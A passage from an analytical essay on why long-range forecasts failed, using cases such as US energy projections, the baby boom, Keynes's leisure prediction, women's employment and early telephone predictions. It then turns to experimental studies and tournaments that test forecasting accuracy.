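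The first four methods gave results within 23 quads of one another, and the lowest was 79 quads too high. The Ford Foundation's team got forecasts 85 quads apart by changing its assumptions about conservation. The team chose scenarios that would contrast, which exaggerates the comparison, but the figures fit Ascher's conclusion that assumptions matter more than method.

The National Petroleum Council, an industry body that advised the government, stated its main assumptions for the period to 1985: the economy would grow by 4.2% a year, the population would grow by 1.1% a year, and the real cost of energy would not change. Population grew at almost exactly the assumed rate between 1970 and 2000, but the economy grew by only about 3.3% a year.

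If the council's assumed rate of economic growth is extended to 2000, slower growth explains 29 to 46 of the 102 quads by which its forecast was too high. The other 56 to 73 quads come from energy use per dollar of output, which fell much further than the council expected. The split depends on which of the two assumptions is corrected first.

A later forecast helps to show why energy use per dollar fell. In 1979 the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson forecast energy use in 2000, assuming oil and electricity prices that turned out to be about right. Their forecast was still more than 60% too high, according to Craig and colleagues. Hudson and Jorgenson had underestimated how much people and firms would change their equipment and habits. Models of this kind gave the correct total only with prices several times higher than the real ones.

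Forecasters adjusted slowly after the embargo. *United States Energy Through The Year 2000 (Revised)* (Dupree, 1975) cut the 1972 forecast to about 163 quads, closing less than a third of the gap between that forecast and the actual figure. The Institute for Energy Analysis, led by the physicist Alvin Weinberg, came closer by assuming that both the economy and energy demand would grow more slowly than most analysts thought, and even its high scenario was only 126 quads.

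A wrong assumption can also go unnoticed when a second error cancels it. In 1963, Hans Landsberg and colleagues at Resources for the Future, a research institute, published a forecast of energy demand that was almost exactly right for 1980. They had assumed steady growth, but demand grew faster than that before the 1973 oil embargo and more slowly after it. Anyone checking the forecast in 1980 would have had no reason to doubt the assumption, but by 2000 their middle forecast was more than a third too high. Two decades after publishing the forecast, Landsberg wrote that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing or calculating".

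### Births before and after the baby boom

In the mid-1930s the total fertility rate in the United States, the number of children each woman would have over a lifetime at the birth rates of the time, was slightly more than two. Stevenson and colleagues explain that expert projections from that decade assumed fertility would stay roughly constant, so they showed a population that aged quickly and grew slowly.

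Annual births rose from about 2.3 million in 1933 to 3.1 million in 1943. A demographer could reasonably have attributed this to economic recovery and wartime marriages and expected it to pass. In 1946 the Social Security Administration prepared four population projections with different birth, death and migration rates. By 1950 the actual population was larger than in any of them, and the gap kept widening.

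In 1957, when births peaked, Americans had about 4.3 million children, or 123 for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. At the 1936 rate of 76 per 1,000, the same women would have had about 2.7 million. The assumption of constant fertility therefore accounts for a shortfall of about 1.6 million births in that year alone. Poor data on the number of potential mothers cannot explain much of the error, because even the youngest of these women had been born by 1942.

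Forecasters then had trouble predicting the end of the boom. The Census Bureau's 1967 projections used four fertility assumptions, from 2.45 to 3.35 children per woman. The total fertility rate had already fallen to about 2.6 that year, so only the lowest assumption allowed for a further decline. The rate fell to about 1.7 in 1976 and later recovered somewhat. Women born in the early 1950s had about two children on average.

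Despite this, the lowest of the four projections was for 283 million people in 2000, very close to the census count of 281 million. Fertility was lower than the bureau had assumed, but more immigrants arrived and people lived longer. As with Landsberg's forecast for 1980, the total was nearly right because the errors offset one another.

Assuming constant fertility sometimes works. Kearney and Pardue (2026) show that after the baby boom ended, the American birth rate stayed between about 65 and 71 per 1,000 women of childbearing age for several decades, then began to fall around 2007 and reached 54.6 in 2023. A demographer who assumed in 1985 that the rate would stay constant would have forecast well for twenty years but poorly after that. Nothing in the earlier record indicated when the decline would begin.

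A new method can have the same problem. Social Security's trustees recently began projecting births by following groups of women through their lives instead of using each calendar year's birth rates. The Concord Coalition's *Has the Baby Boom Gone Bust?* agrees that some change was warranted but argues that the new method still relies on optimistic assumptions.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He expected that people would then have enough and could share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

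Keynes's assumption that incomes would rise four to eight times over a century held, and it required growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. By 2019, with eleven years to go, output per person had grown about sevenfold in the United States and more than fourfold in Britain. Keynes had made the forecast conditional on no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began within a decade, and the world's population has nearly quadrupled. Incomes rose anyway, so a forecast can succeed even when some of its stated assumptions are wrong.

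Keynes's assumption about leisure was mostly wrong. Production workers in American manufacturing worked about 44 hours a week in 1929 and about 42 in 2019. All private-sector employees, including part-time staff, averaged about 34 hours in 2019. Working time has fallen more over a lifetime, because people stay in education longer, have more paid holiday and spend more years in retirement. Germans work fewer hours than people in almost any other rich country, but they still work about 1,400 a year, or 27 a week.

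Nearly all of the error in the fifteen-hour forecast therefore came from Keynes's assumption about what people would choose, rather than from his growth rates. But the two assumptions were connected. If Americans in 2019 had worked 15 hours a week instead of 34, with the same output per hour, output per person would have been about three times its 1930 level (7 × 15/34). That is below Keynes's range, so his income forecast was right partly because people did not take the leisure he expected.

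Even so, growth had made people rich enough to take the extra leisure, as with the shorter hours that Kahn and Wiener expected. Keynes had seen one possible reason why people might not take it. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever others have from the desire to be better off than others, and he admitted that the second might be insatiable. He then based his forecast on the first, a cultural assumption that failed.

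### Women's employment, underestimated and then overestimated

Labour economists after the Second World War generally expected the share of each group in work to change slowly, because it depended on deeply rooted customs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics made its projections for 1980 on much the same basis. *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?* (1982) gives the bureau's forecasts of the *participation rate*, the share of people who have a job or are looking for one, for women aged 25 to 34:

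| Year of forecast | Rate at the time | Forecast for 1980 | Actual rate in 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 38.5% | 40.3% | 65.5% |
| 1970 | 45.0% | 46.5% | 65.5% |

In 1965 the bureau expected the rate to rise by less than two points in fifteen years. By 1970 it had already risen by more than six points, but the bureau started its next forecast from the higher rate and again added less than two. This is a simple case of assumption drag. The forecasters accepted the new figures but did not expect the rate to keep rising as fast, and they still assumed that most young women would leave work when they married or had children.

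The 1970 forecast put 37 million women in the labour force of 1980, but the actual number was 45 million. Almost all of those women were already alive and counted in 1970, so the error came from the assumed participation rates. The rate for women aged 25 to 34 accounts for about 3.5 million of the eight million shortfall. The forecast for the whole labour force was much closer, at 101 million against an actual 107 million, partly because the bureau's overestimate of two million men offset some of the shortfall in women.

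By 1983 women's employment had risen so quickly that forecasters could make the opposite mistake of overestimating its growth. The sociologist Kingsley Davis wrote that, at the pace of 1960 to 1980, the participation rate of married women aged 25 to 44 would match that of married men, 97.1%, "in only fifteen years!" In *What we got wrong*, its review of failed predictions, the European Union's security research institute (EUISS) quotes this as an example of linear thinking and says the rate levelled off at 60% in the early 1990s.

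That reply uses the wrong group, because the official rate that levelled off at about 61% is for all married women, including those past retirement age. Similarly, *Labor force statistics from a family perspective* (1983) gives a rate of 79% for all husbands in March 1983, compared with 97.1% for husbands aged 25 to 44. In 1995, the official rate for married women was about 72% at ages 25 to 34 and 76% at ages 35 to 44, or about 74% for the two groups together, so Davis's figure was about 23 points too high, not 37.

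Nor was the extrapolation linear. The rate for married women aged 25 to 44 was about 33% in 1960 and 60% in 1980. Adding the same number of points each year would have brought it to about 80% by 1995. To get close to 97%, Davis must have assumed that the rate would keep growing by about the same *percentage* each year:

60% × (60/33)<sup>15/20</sup> ≈ 94%.

By this rough calculation, the choice of compound growth accounts for about 17 of the 23 points, and the slowdown after 1980 for only about six. A share of people cannot grow at a constant percentage for long before it passes 100%. The energy analyst Chauncey Starr had made a similar projection in the 1960s. He assumed that electricity's share of American energy use would keep growing at 2.6% a year and reach 50% in 2000, when the actual share was 33%.

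Davis wrote that the rate "would" reach 97.1% at the earlier pace, and he may have meant only to show how fast family life was changing. If so, his conditional statement was correct, and anyone who took it as a forecast misread it.

Forecasters can guard against this kind of error by asking how much of a change is left to happen. In the late 1970s the California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. It correctly expected growth in electricity demand to slow, although the laws that followed from its analysis also helped slow it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made a similar judgment about women's employment in the year Davis wrote. *The 1995 labor force* (1983) projected a "continued, but slower, rise" in participation among women aged 20 to 44, which is what happened.

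## Case studies of family, gender and political order in old visions of the future

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics twice underestimated how many young women would be working in 1980. Official figures can be used to measure the errors, but not to find out what else the forecasters would have had to imagine differently to get the number right. Close reading of individual texts can help with this, because it covers details that someone scoring a forecast's accuracy would not mark, such as who cooks, who waits by the telephone and which countries still exist.

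### Six sources of error and a claim about women

In its review of failed predictions, the EU security institute EUISS attributes the errors to status quo bias, linear thinking, "exclusionary" thinking (the belief that a new thing must replace an old one), emotions such as fear and hope, lack of knowledge, and policy changes that prevent the predicted outcome.

Status quo bias sounds closest to a carried-over assumption, but EUISS uses the term loosely. It applies it both to futurists who failed to foresee women's move into paid work and to futurists who thought rising divorce would end marriage. These are opposite mistakes, because the first group assumed women's employment would stay at the same level, while the second assumed marriage would keep declining at the same rate. A label that covers both fits almost any failed forecast in hindsight, so it gives little guidance to someone writing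 a new one.

EUISS also states that women's role in the labour force "was not anticipated by any futurist", perhaps partly because most futurists were men. Its only source for the passage is an article about the shortage of women in the profession. Taken literally, the statement is wrong. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), set in the year 2000, gave women financial independence, as National Journal's *False Prophets* (1999) points out. Bellamy's women serve in a national "industrial army", though in a separate branch with lighter work and shorter hours. In 1905 the Bengali writer Rokeya Hossain imagined a country where women ran the government and the laboratories while men stayed indoors. Her story was a satire with no date, so it could not be checked against events, but it shows that the idea existed. Margaret Mead wrote about narrowing gender roles in 1967, and the OECD's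 forecasters overestimated women's employment in most of the countries they covered.

Many well-known forecasters of the mid-twentieth century predicted changes to nearly everything around the housewife but assumed she would remain one. *Asking the wrong questions* (2017) describes its writer's grandfather, who predicted much of the modern world but could not imagine, in the 1950s, why his own daughter wanted to work. It also describes the science fiction of the time as 1950s society with robots, in which passengers queue to buy paper tickets for interstellar liners.

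EUISS does not explain how it chose its examples, so they can show how an assumption fails but not how often. The details also need checking. EUISS notes that people once expected the horse to disappear, and says the world now has 58 million horses, nearly four times as many as in 1914. That would imply about 15 million horses worldwide in 1914, but the United States alone had about 20 million that year.

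### Bellamy's credit card

National Journal counts credit cards and women's financial independence among Bellamy's successes, and a world without money, jails or lawyers among his failures. A scored audit would probably do the same. In the novel, however, the card, the independence and the absence of money are parts of one arrangement. The state employs everyone and gives each citizen an equal yearly credit to spend with a card at public stores. A wife has her own credit, so she does not depend on her husband.

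By 2000 American women had far more financial independence than in 1888, mostly because of wages, paid in money by ordinary employers, and changes in property and credit law. Bellamy was right about the outcome but wrong about almost every institution that was supposed to bring it about. An audit should count his forecast as correct, but it is weak evidence that his reasoning would have worked for another forecast.

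### The housewife and her machines

In December 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* printed *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years*, a list of predictions by John Elfreth Watkins. Watkins (1900) expected families to buy ready-cooked meals from central "electric laboratories", which would deliver the food by pneumatic tube or motor wagon and take back the dirty dishes. The laboratories would have electric coffee-grinders, egg-beaters, potato-mashers and dishwashers. Manufacturers later made nearly all of these machines, but they sold them to families for their own kitchens.

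Many later forecasters, including Kaempffert, assumed that each family would own its machines and that a wife would be at home to run them. The institutional assumption that families would keep private kitchens largely held, although restaurants and food factories took over some of the cooking. The cultural assumption that wives would be at home all day proved wrong.

Before most homes had electricity, writers had already disputed the assumptions that housework belonged in the home and that wives should do it. Bellamy's characters eat in public dining rooms and send their washing to public laundries. Charlotte Perkins Gilman argued in 1898 that women should earn their own living and that professionals should do the cooking. So a forecaster in 1950 who assumed that women would still be housewives was taking one side of an old argument, perhaps without noticing.

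As married women moved into paid work, forecasters could no longer assume a housewife at home, but some still expected the housework to stay the same. They expected a machine to take over her duties, as Glenn Seaborg did with the robot maid. In an article of 1985–86 quoted in *Surviving The Information Age* (2022), Bernie Woller predicted that personal robots would wash windows, make beds and vacuum floors within ten years. More than half of American wives already had jobs or were looking for them. Robot vacuum cleaners went on general sale in the early 2000s, several years later than Woller predicted, and families did not get robots that made beds.

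Families adapted mainly by doing less housework. In American time-diary surveys, women's weekly housework hours fell by about two fifths between 1965 and 1995, while men's roughly doubled from a low starting point. Seaborg and Woller asked what would do the housework, but seem not to have considered that people might leave some of it undone.

### Telephones and errand boys

The MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied 186 predictions about the telephone, made over 65 years, for his 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone*. He had also contributed to a 1968 book of forecasts. The historian Jill Lepore, quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), later reviewed the 1968 book and counted Pool among its more prescient contributors. She found that inventors had produced most of the expected machines, but most of those machines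 had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated".

Pool separated predictions about how people would use the telephone from predictions about how society would change as a result. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, report that he found the best forecasters had considered the technology and the market together. Book and Frontani applied his categories to 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995, but did not mark the predictions right or wrong, because most were too vague to measure.

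In May 1879 William Preece, electrician to the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that he did not expect the British public to adopt the telephone widely. Americans might need it, he said, but Britain had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys, and things of that kind" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Hello?*, 2009). Elon University's *1870s* dates the statement to 1878 and includes a further remark that a lack of servants had forced Americans to use such devices at home.

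The remark made economic sense, though people now repeat it as a joke. The historian Michael Kay reports in *Troublesome telephony* (2015) that a telephone subscription in London cost £20 a year, while the Post Office paid its youngest telegraph boys seven shillings a week, or £18 4*s*. a year. A boy could also carry parcels and reach people who had no telephone. In towns where a subscription cost only £15, a boy on London wages would have cost more. A Leeds solicitor complained in 1881 that telephoning took him longer than walking to nine out of ten of the offices he wanted to reach.

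Preece mistakenly expected young labour to stay cheap compared with telephones. He made an institutional assumption about labour and a technical one about the cost and quality of telephones. The companies that opened London's first exchanges within four months of his evidence evidently disagreed. Over the following decades, telephone service improved and became cheaper relative to wages, while boys stayed longer at school and fewer people went into domestic service.

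Claude Fischer (1990) studied American telephone companies' advertising in *Gardez le contact! L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité* and found that the companies expected people to use the telephone as they had used the telegraph, for short, practical messages. The companies suggested that housewives order groceries by telephone, and they discouraged gossip. They did not begin to promote conversation until the 1920s, although Alexander Graham Bell had predicted social uses from the start, as Lienhard notes in *Telephone Use*. The companies' assumption ended because customers, many of them women at home, chatted anyway.

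An institutional assumption about the same industry lasted much longer. In 1910 Herbert Casson wrote in *The Future of the Telephone* that the American system would be national and "will not be competitive". AT&T was already close to a monopoly. Rival firms and government lawyers challenged its position, and in 1913 it agreed to sell its telegraph business and connect independent exchanges to its long-distance lines. But it stayed dominant until 1984, when an antitrust case forced it to give up its local networks. Casson's forecast would have looked right in 1960 and wrong in 1990, so whether an assumption is parochial can depend on how far ahead the forecaster was looking.

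In hindsight, people also overlook some of the alternatives that were once taken seriously. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) reports that many early enthusiasts thought of the telephone as a way to broadcast concerts and news. A Hungarian company started such a service in 1893 and eventually had over six thousand subscribers, but radio put an end to the idea. Pool warned that explaining the past is almost as hard as predicting the future. Some of the best stories may not be true. Elon University reprints a scornful report in which Western Union supposedly refused to buy Bell's patent, but adds that some historians believe the account is apocryphal.

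### Watkins and the map of 1900

Watkins wrote that he compiled his list by asking the "wisest and most careful men" in America's scientific institutions about their own fields. This was in effect a one-round expert survey, though he did not report who said what or how far they agreed.

EUISS opens its review by making fun of the list, which includes an alphabet without C, X or Q and the extermination of flies and mosquitoes. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) considers Watkins one of the few predictors who deserve to be remembered. Readers can find support for either view, depending on which entries they pick. Several entries also combine a new invention or a large change with some feature of life in 1900:

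| What Watkins expected | What he carried over | In 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless calls from mid-Atlantic | The husband travels and the wife is "in her boudoir in Chicago" | Such calls were possible, and most wives had paid jobs |
| Live pictures and sound from abroad | Europe still crowns kings | Live television existed, but Germany, Austria, Russia and Italy were republics |
| A short trip from suburb to office for a penny | Money keeps roughly its value | Suburbs had grown, and prices were about twenty times higher |
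| 350 to 500 million people in "America and its possessions" | The United States keeps gaining territory | 281 million people, and no new Latin American states |

Watkins expected some changes in women's lives. He predicted free university education for every man and woman, and automatic exchanges that would replace the "hello girl", the female telephone operator. By 2000 most American university students were women, though few studied for free. But he illustrated long-distance calls with a couple, the man at sea and the woman at home. Someone scoring his forecast would correctly mark the call as a success and ignore the couple's roles.

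Watkins's population forecast assumed that other countries would join the United States. He expected Nicaragua to ask to join after the completion of "the great canal", with Mexico next. Several South and Central American republics would follow, to escape European powers looking for territory. In 2000 Mexico had about 98 million people and Nicaragua about five million. Adding them to the 281 million in the United States gives 384 million, within Watkins's range. His estimate of population growth may therefore have been reasonable, and his mistaken assumption that these countries would join would explain the miss.

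Americans were arguing about that assumption as he wrote. The United States had taken Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines in 1898, and William Jennings Bryan had just lost a presidential election in which he campaigned against imperialism. Two years later Congress chose a canal route through Panama instead of Nicaragua. American governments kept intervening in Central America, but mostly to gain influence and bases, not new states.

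### Powers that were supposed to last

In 1900 every large European country except France had a monarch, and European states ruled most of Africa and much of Asia. People could easily assume this would last. The First World War brought down the monarchies of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, and most of the overseas empires broke up in the thirty years after 1945. Many people had opposed the empires long before then. The Indian National Congress, for example, first met in 1885, though it did not demand full independence until decades later.

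Kahn and Wiener's assumption that the Soviet Union would survive also had critics, some of whom National Journal cites. George Kennan, an American diplomat, wrote in 1947 that the country could weaken overnight if the Communist Party lost its unity. The historian Robert Conquest argued in 1960 that the country's politics did not suit its economy, and in the 1980s the strategist Edward Luttwak expected its nationalities to break it up.

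These critics would get little credit in an audit of forecasts. Conquest wrote that "another decade or two may see enormous changes", and Mullins's rules exclude forecasts that use "may". Even if Mullins had read it as a firm forecast of collapse within twenty years, the 30% margin would have run out in 1986, five years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Close reading shows the reasoning behind such a forecast, but it is also biased towards people whom events later supported. Observers had been predicting the end of Soviet rule since 1917, and most of them got the timing wrong.

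### Expecting too much change

Forecasters who expected society to change also made mistakes. When divorce rose from the 1960s onwards, several futurists predicted the end of marriage. According to EUISS, marriage rates fell to about half their earlier level and have been stable since the 1990s. The futurists were right that marriage would decline, and a forecaster who assumed that people would go on marrying as they did in 1960 was also badly wrong. But the futurists did not ask why some couples might still want to marry, and they overlooked people who could not yet do so. In 2001 the Netherlands became the first country to let same-sex couples marry, after long campaigns by people who wanted that right.

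Engineers and journalists often expected better communication to unite the world. Elon University quotes John Carty, a chief engineer of AT&T, who wrote that a world telephone system would require a common language, or a common understanding of languages, and join all peoples "into one brotherhood". Rayman lists other predictions, including that the telephone would end regional dialects, letter-writing and home life. The world got its telephone system, but wars continued and people still speak thousands of languages. In his 1992 history of the telephone, Fischer concluded that Americans had used it "to more vigorously pursue their characteristic ways of life".

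EUISS says H. G. Wells was convinced that all languages would soon merge into one, probably French, but Paul Crabtree, who examined the same book, credits him with foreseeing the spread of English. Both descriptions may simplify a longer argument, so Carty's own words are better evidence that people expected a common language.

Similar hopes returned with the internet. Book and Frontani quote Al Gore, then vice president, on the emergence of "a truly global civilization", and they found several forecasts of a cashless society. Bellamy had gone further and abolished money itself. Bellamy, who imagined a new order, also expected the world to unite eventually as one nation, and Watkins, who extended the expansion of his own day, expected countries to merge too. Instead, the number of independent states rose from roughly fifty in 1900 to about 190 in 2000, largely because empires broke up.

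Fear produced overestimates as well. In a 1960 debate John F. Kennedy suggested that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have nuclear weapons by 1964. China became the fifth that year. In 1967 Kahn wrote that as many as 50 countries might have access to them by the 1990s, an overestimate of 42, according to National Journal. EUISS treats some failed forecasts as successful warnings, and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons may have helped keep the number below Kahn's. The treaty came four years too late to explain Kennedy's error.

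American officials made a similarly hopeful forecast about poverty. In 1964 President Johnson's economic advisers calculated that about $11 billion a year would bring every poor family up to a minimum income, and two years later the head of the anti-poverty programme called ending poverty by 1976 a "realistic goal". They assumed that Congress would keep funding the programmes and that people would not change their behaviour in response to them. H. Ralph Taylor, who ran one of those programmes, later blamed a lack of money, especially after the war in Vietnam escalated. Charles Schultze, Johnson's budget director, thought the government had found changing people's behaviour much harder than building highways. The official poverty rate fell from 19% in 1964 to about 12% in 1976, and was still above 11% in 2000.

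## Experiments and forecasting tournaments on social and political change

The forecasters in the case studies sometimes expected too little change and sometimes too much, but historians and journalists picked many of those cases because they were striking. If researchers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, they can test more fairly whether people expect the future to resemble the present, and whether that is a mistake.

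### The end of history illusion

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The study then compared the predictions of people at one age with the memories of people ten years older. If 30-year-olds expect to change less by 40 than 40-year-olds say they have changed since 30, at least one group is probably mistaken.

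In all three main comparisons, people predicted less change than the older group reported:

| Subject | Participants | Standardized effect | Approximate gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| Core values | 2,717 | 0.46 | 0.9 |
| Favourite music, food, holidays and hobbies, and best friend | 7,130 | 0.19 | 0.4 |

With two groups of similar size, the gap is roughly twice the standardized effect. The gap for values and preferences was smaller among older people but did not disappear. These participants joined the study through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about 80% were women.

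A smaller study of 170 people measured the mistake in dollars. Participants said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others said they would pay only $80 to see, within a week, the band they had liked best ten years earlier.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study by Quoidbach and colleagues relied on people's memories instead of measuring actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly checked this against an American survey that tested the same adults' personalities twice, about nine years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the survey's two sets of scores had a similarity of 0.52. For their own participants, the figure was 0.51 between current and remembered personalities and 0.65 between current and predicted ones. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change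 but predict too little, although the survey and the study used different participants and questionnaires.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a harder problem, which the science writer David Berreby summarised. Someone who can't name a specific change may still expect to change. Suppose each of five preferences has a 40% chance of changing in ten years. The best guess for each is "the same", so a sensible person gives that answer all five times. But on average two of the five will change, and if the changes are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 92%. Quoidbach and colleagues had also asked 1,163 people how much they would "change as a person", and again found less predicted change than remembered change. That question avoids Ellenberg's problem, but the comparison still depends on how well people remember their past selves.

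Later researchers followed the same people over time. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three rounds of the American survey, in which 2,390 adults rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating ten years ahead. They found that 38% predicted the right amount of change, 26% too much and 36% too little. They concluded that most people either were accurate or expected too much change, which is correct, but more people expected too little change than too much.

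Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and found that people's ratings moved about 0.15 points more than they had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied by restating their own original finding. Ellenberg's objection also weakens the reanalysis. A person who thinks life is equally likely to get one point better or one point worse should predict no change, even though a change is certain. Ratings also vary somewhat between interviews for no lasting reason, which adds to the measured change. These two effects could produce a gap of 0.15 points without any illusion.

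The basic pattern has appeared in other groups. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes a cross-cultural study that found Americans particularly susceptible to it. *Forever young* (2024) reports the same pattern in children aged 4 to 11.

### From one's own tastes to a society

The illusion may not extend to predictions about other people. In the last experiment in *Forever young*, it disappeared when 83 children answered questions about someone else. The social psychologist Leaf Van Boven, quoted by SciTechDaily, says adults don't have the illusion about others either. A forecaster describing a future society mostly predicts what other people will do, so these experiments don't explain why Kaempffert expected Jane Dobson to be at home all day.

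Change in individuals also differs from change in a society. Quoidbach and colleagues compare people to the elevators in a skyscraper, which each go up and down while their average height stays about the same. In the American survey, average life satisfaction was about 7.9 in every round, although about two thirds of people gave a different rating at the end than at the start. A society can also change while its adults keep their habits, because younger people with different habits replace them.

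Quoidbach and colleagues propose, as one explanation, that people may find it hard to imagine a particular change and conclude that it is unlikely. This could also apply to changes in society. A writer in 1950 who could not picture a household without a housewife might have made that mistake, but the experiments did not test it.

### Social scientists and twelve American trends

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, tested predictions about society directly. In May 2020, 86 teams of researchers received just over three years of monthly American data and forecast the next twelve months. They could choose from twelve measures, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarization, and racial and gender bias. In a second tournament that November, 120 teams used newer data to forecast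 the remaining six months.

The organisers compared the teams with three simple statistical methods. The first used the average of past values, the second started from recent values and added random changes like those in the past, and the third extended a straight-line trend. The first two assume that things will stay roughly as they have been. In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three methods on only one of the twelve measures, openly stated bias about gender and careers. In the second, they did so on five, all about racial or gender bias. The scientists were also no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public, though they did better on a few measures, most clearly life satisfaction.

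Many forecasts in the first tournament began close to the latest figures, from just before or at the start of the pandemic, and predicted too little change. On a scale where 1 equalled the typical month-to-month change in the earlier data, the average error was 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the next six. Forecasts usually get less accurate further into the future, but these improved because several measures moved sharply and then began to return to their earlier levels. Assuming continuity was therefore a bigger mistake for the summer of 2020 than for the following winter.

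The more accurate teams tended to use past data and simpler statistical models. They were also more likely to have members who had published on the subject or had entered forecasting tournaments before. These advantages were small, with prior tournament experience and model simplicity each explaining only about 1% of the variation in accuracy. About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and in the first tournament those teams did no better than the public. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

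Teams that revised their forecasts in November improved, but newcomers did just as well. The six months of new data seem to have helped more than having been wrong before.

A one-year tournament also makes assuming continuity look safer than it is over decades. If a forecaster in 1965 had assumed that young American women's labor force participation rate would stay the same, the forecast would have been off by less than two percentage points after a year, at the average pace of the period, but by 27 points in 1980.

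### Borders and nuclear weapons over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected some much longer-range forecasts as a sideline to a study of expert judgment. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them once the last dates had passed. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, plus 40 about border changes and secessions. Four of the first group and 11 of the second were experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the second were experts on border conflicts. On each subject, the others were highly educated generalists.

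For each forecast, the researchers calculated (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average is called a Brier score, and a lower score is better. Someone who always gives a probability of zero gets a score equal to the share of events that happened.

| Subject | Years ahead | Always "no change" | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
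| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders and secession | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts did better because they knew which countries to worry about. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and 9% to those that didn't. Border experts gave 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to the others, no better than the generalists did. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the principles behind the requirements for a bomb are better understood than those behind secession.

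Over 25 years, the forecasters' average probability was about six percentage points too high for nuclear weapons and about three points too low for border changes, so they did not consistently expect things to stay as they were.

Both groups forecast more accurately than a prediction of "no change" over 25 years, which is encouraging, but the test was small and favourable to them. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they call the period "placid". The forecasters also worked quickly, using a scale with no option between zero and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero.

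The study cannot show whether experts would have foreseen the break-up of the Soviet Union, because the researchers did not ask about borders until 1997. Questionnaires, like forecasts, can carry over institutional assumptions. The researchers' list for 1988 omitted Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which were then Soviet republics. Both became independent in 1991 with Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, and both appeared on the 1997 list.

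### Ten institutions over fifty years

Assuming that an institution will last is often the best guess, even though the case studies include many that did not. In Tetlock's sample, "no change" was the right answer to 31 of the 40 border questions after 25 years, although the researchers had picked places where change seemed possible. This does not conflict with Wise's finding on published predictions of no change, because those predictions mostly concern things already in doubt.

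The nine border changes correspond to a risk of about 1% a year, because 0.99<sup>25</sup> ≈ 0.78. Suppose an institution has the same 1% chance of breaking down each year. The probability that it survives fifty years is

0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61,

so a forecaster who has to choose should assume it will still exist. At a constant 1%, survival remains the better guess for about 69 years. At 2% a year, it stops being the better guess after about 34.

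Now suppose a scenario includes ten such institutions, and they fail independently. The probability that all ten survive is

(0.99<sup>50</sup>)<sup>10</sup> = 0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.007.

On average, about four of the institutions will have disappeared. The forecaster made the best available guess about each one, but the scenario as a whole is almost certainly wrong about at least one of them. The same is true of Ellenberg's five preferences.

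People tend to underestimate how such risks build up. A 10% risk over five years becomes 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%, over 25 years if the rate stays constant. Most of Tetlock and colleagues' forecasters who began with 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than a constant rate would imply. They may have expected the danger to pass, but they may also have stayed too close to their first estimate.

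The result changes greatly if institutions fail together. In the table, each institution still has a 1% yearly risk of failing, but some or all of that risk comes from a single event that would end all ten, such as a major war.

| Source of the risk | A given institution survives 50 years | All ten survive | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 61% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Half separate, half shared | 61% | 6% | 22% |
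| One shared cause | 61% | 61% | 39% |

The expected number of failures is about four in every row. If the causes are separate, a forecaster can expect a few of the ten institutions to fail without knowing which. But if they share one cause, all ten will most likely survive, and otherwise all ten will fail. The forecaster would then need a second scenario without any of them, because correcting a few details of the first would not help.

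Real institutions are probably somewhere in between. Of the nine border changes in Tetlock's sample, three involved Ethiopia and five involved the former Soviet Union or Yugoslavia, although the questions also focused on some of these places. The collapse of communist rule in Europe is a clearer example, since it led to the end of three of the countries in Kahn and Wiener's table within three years.

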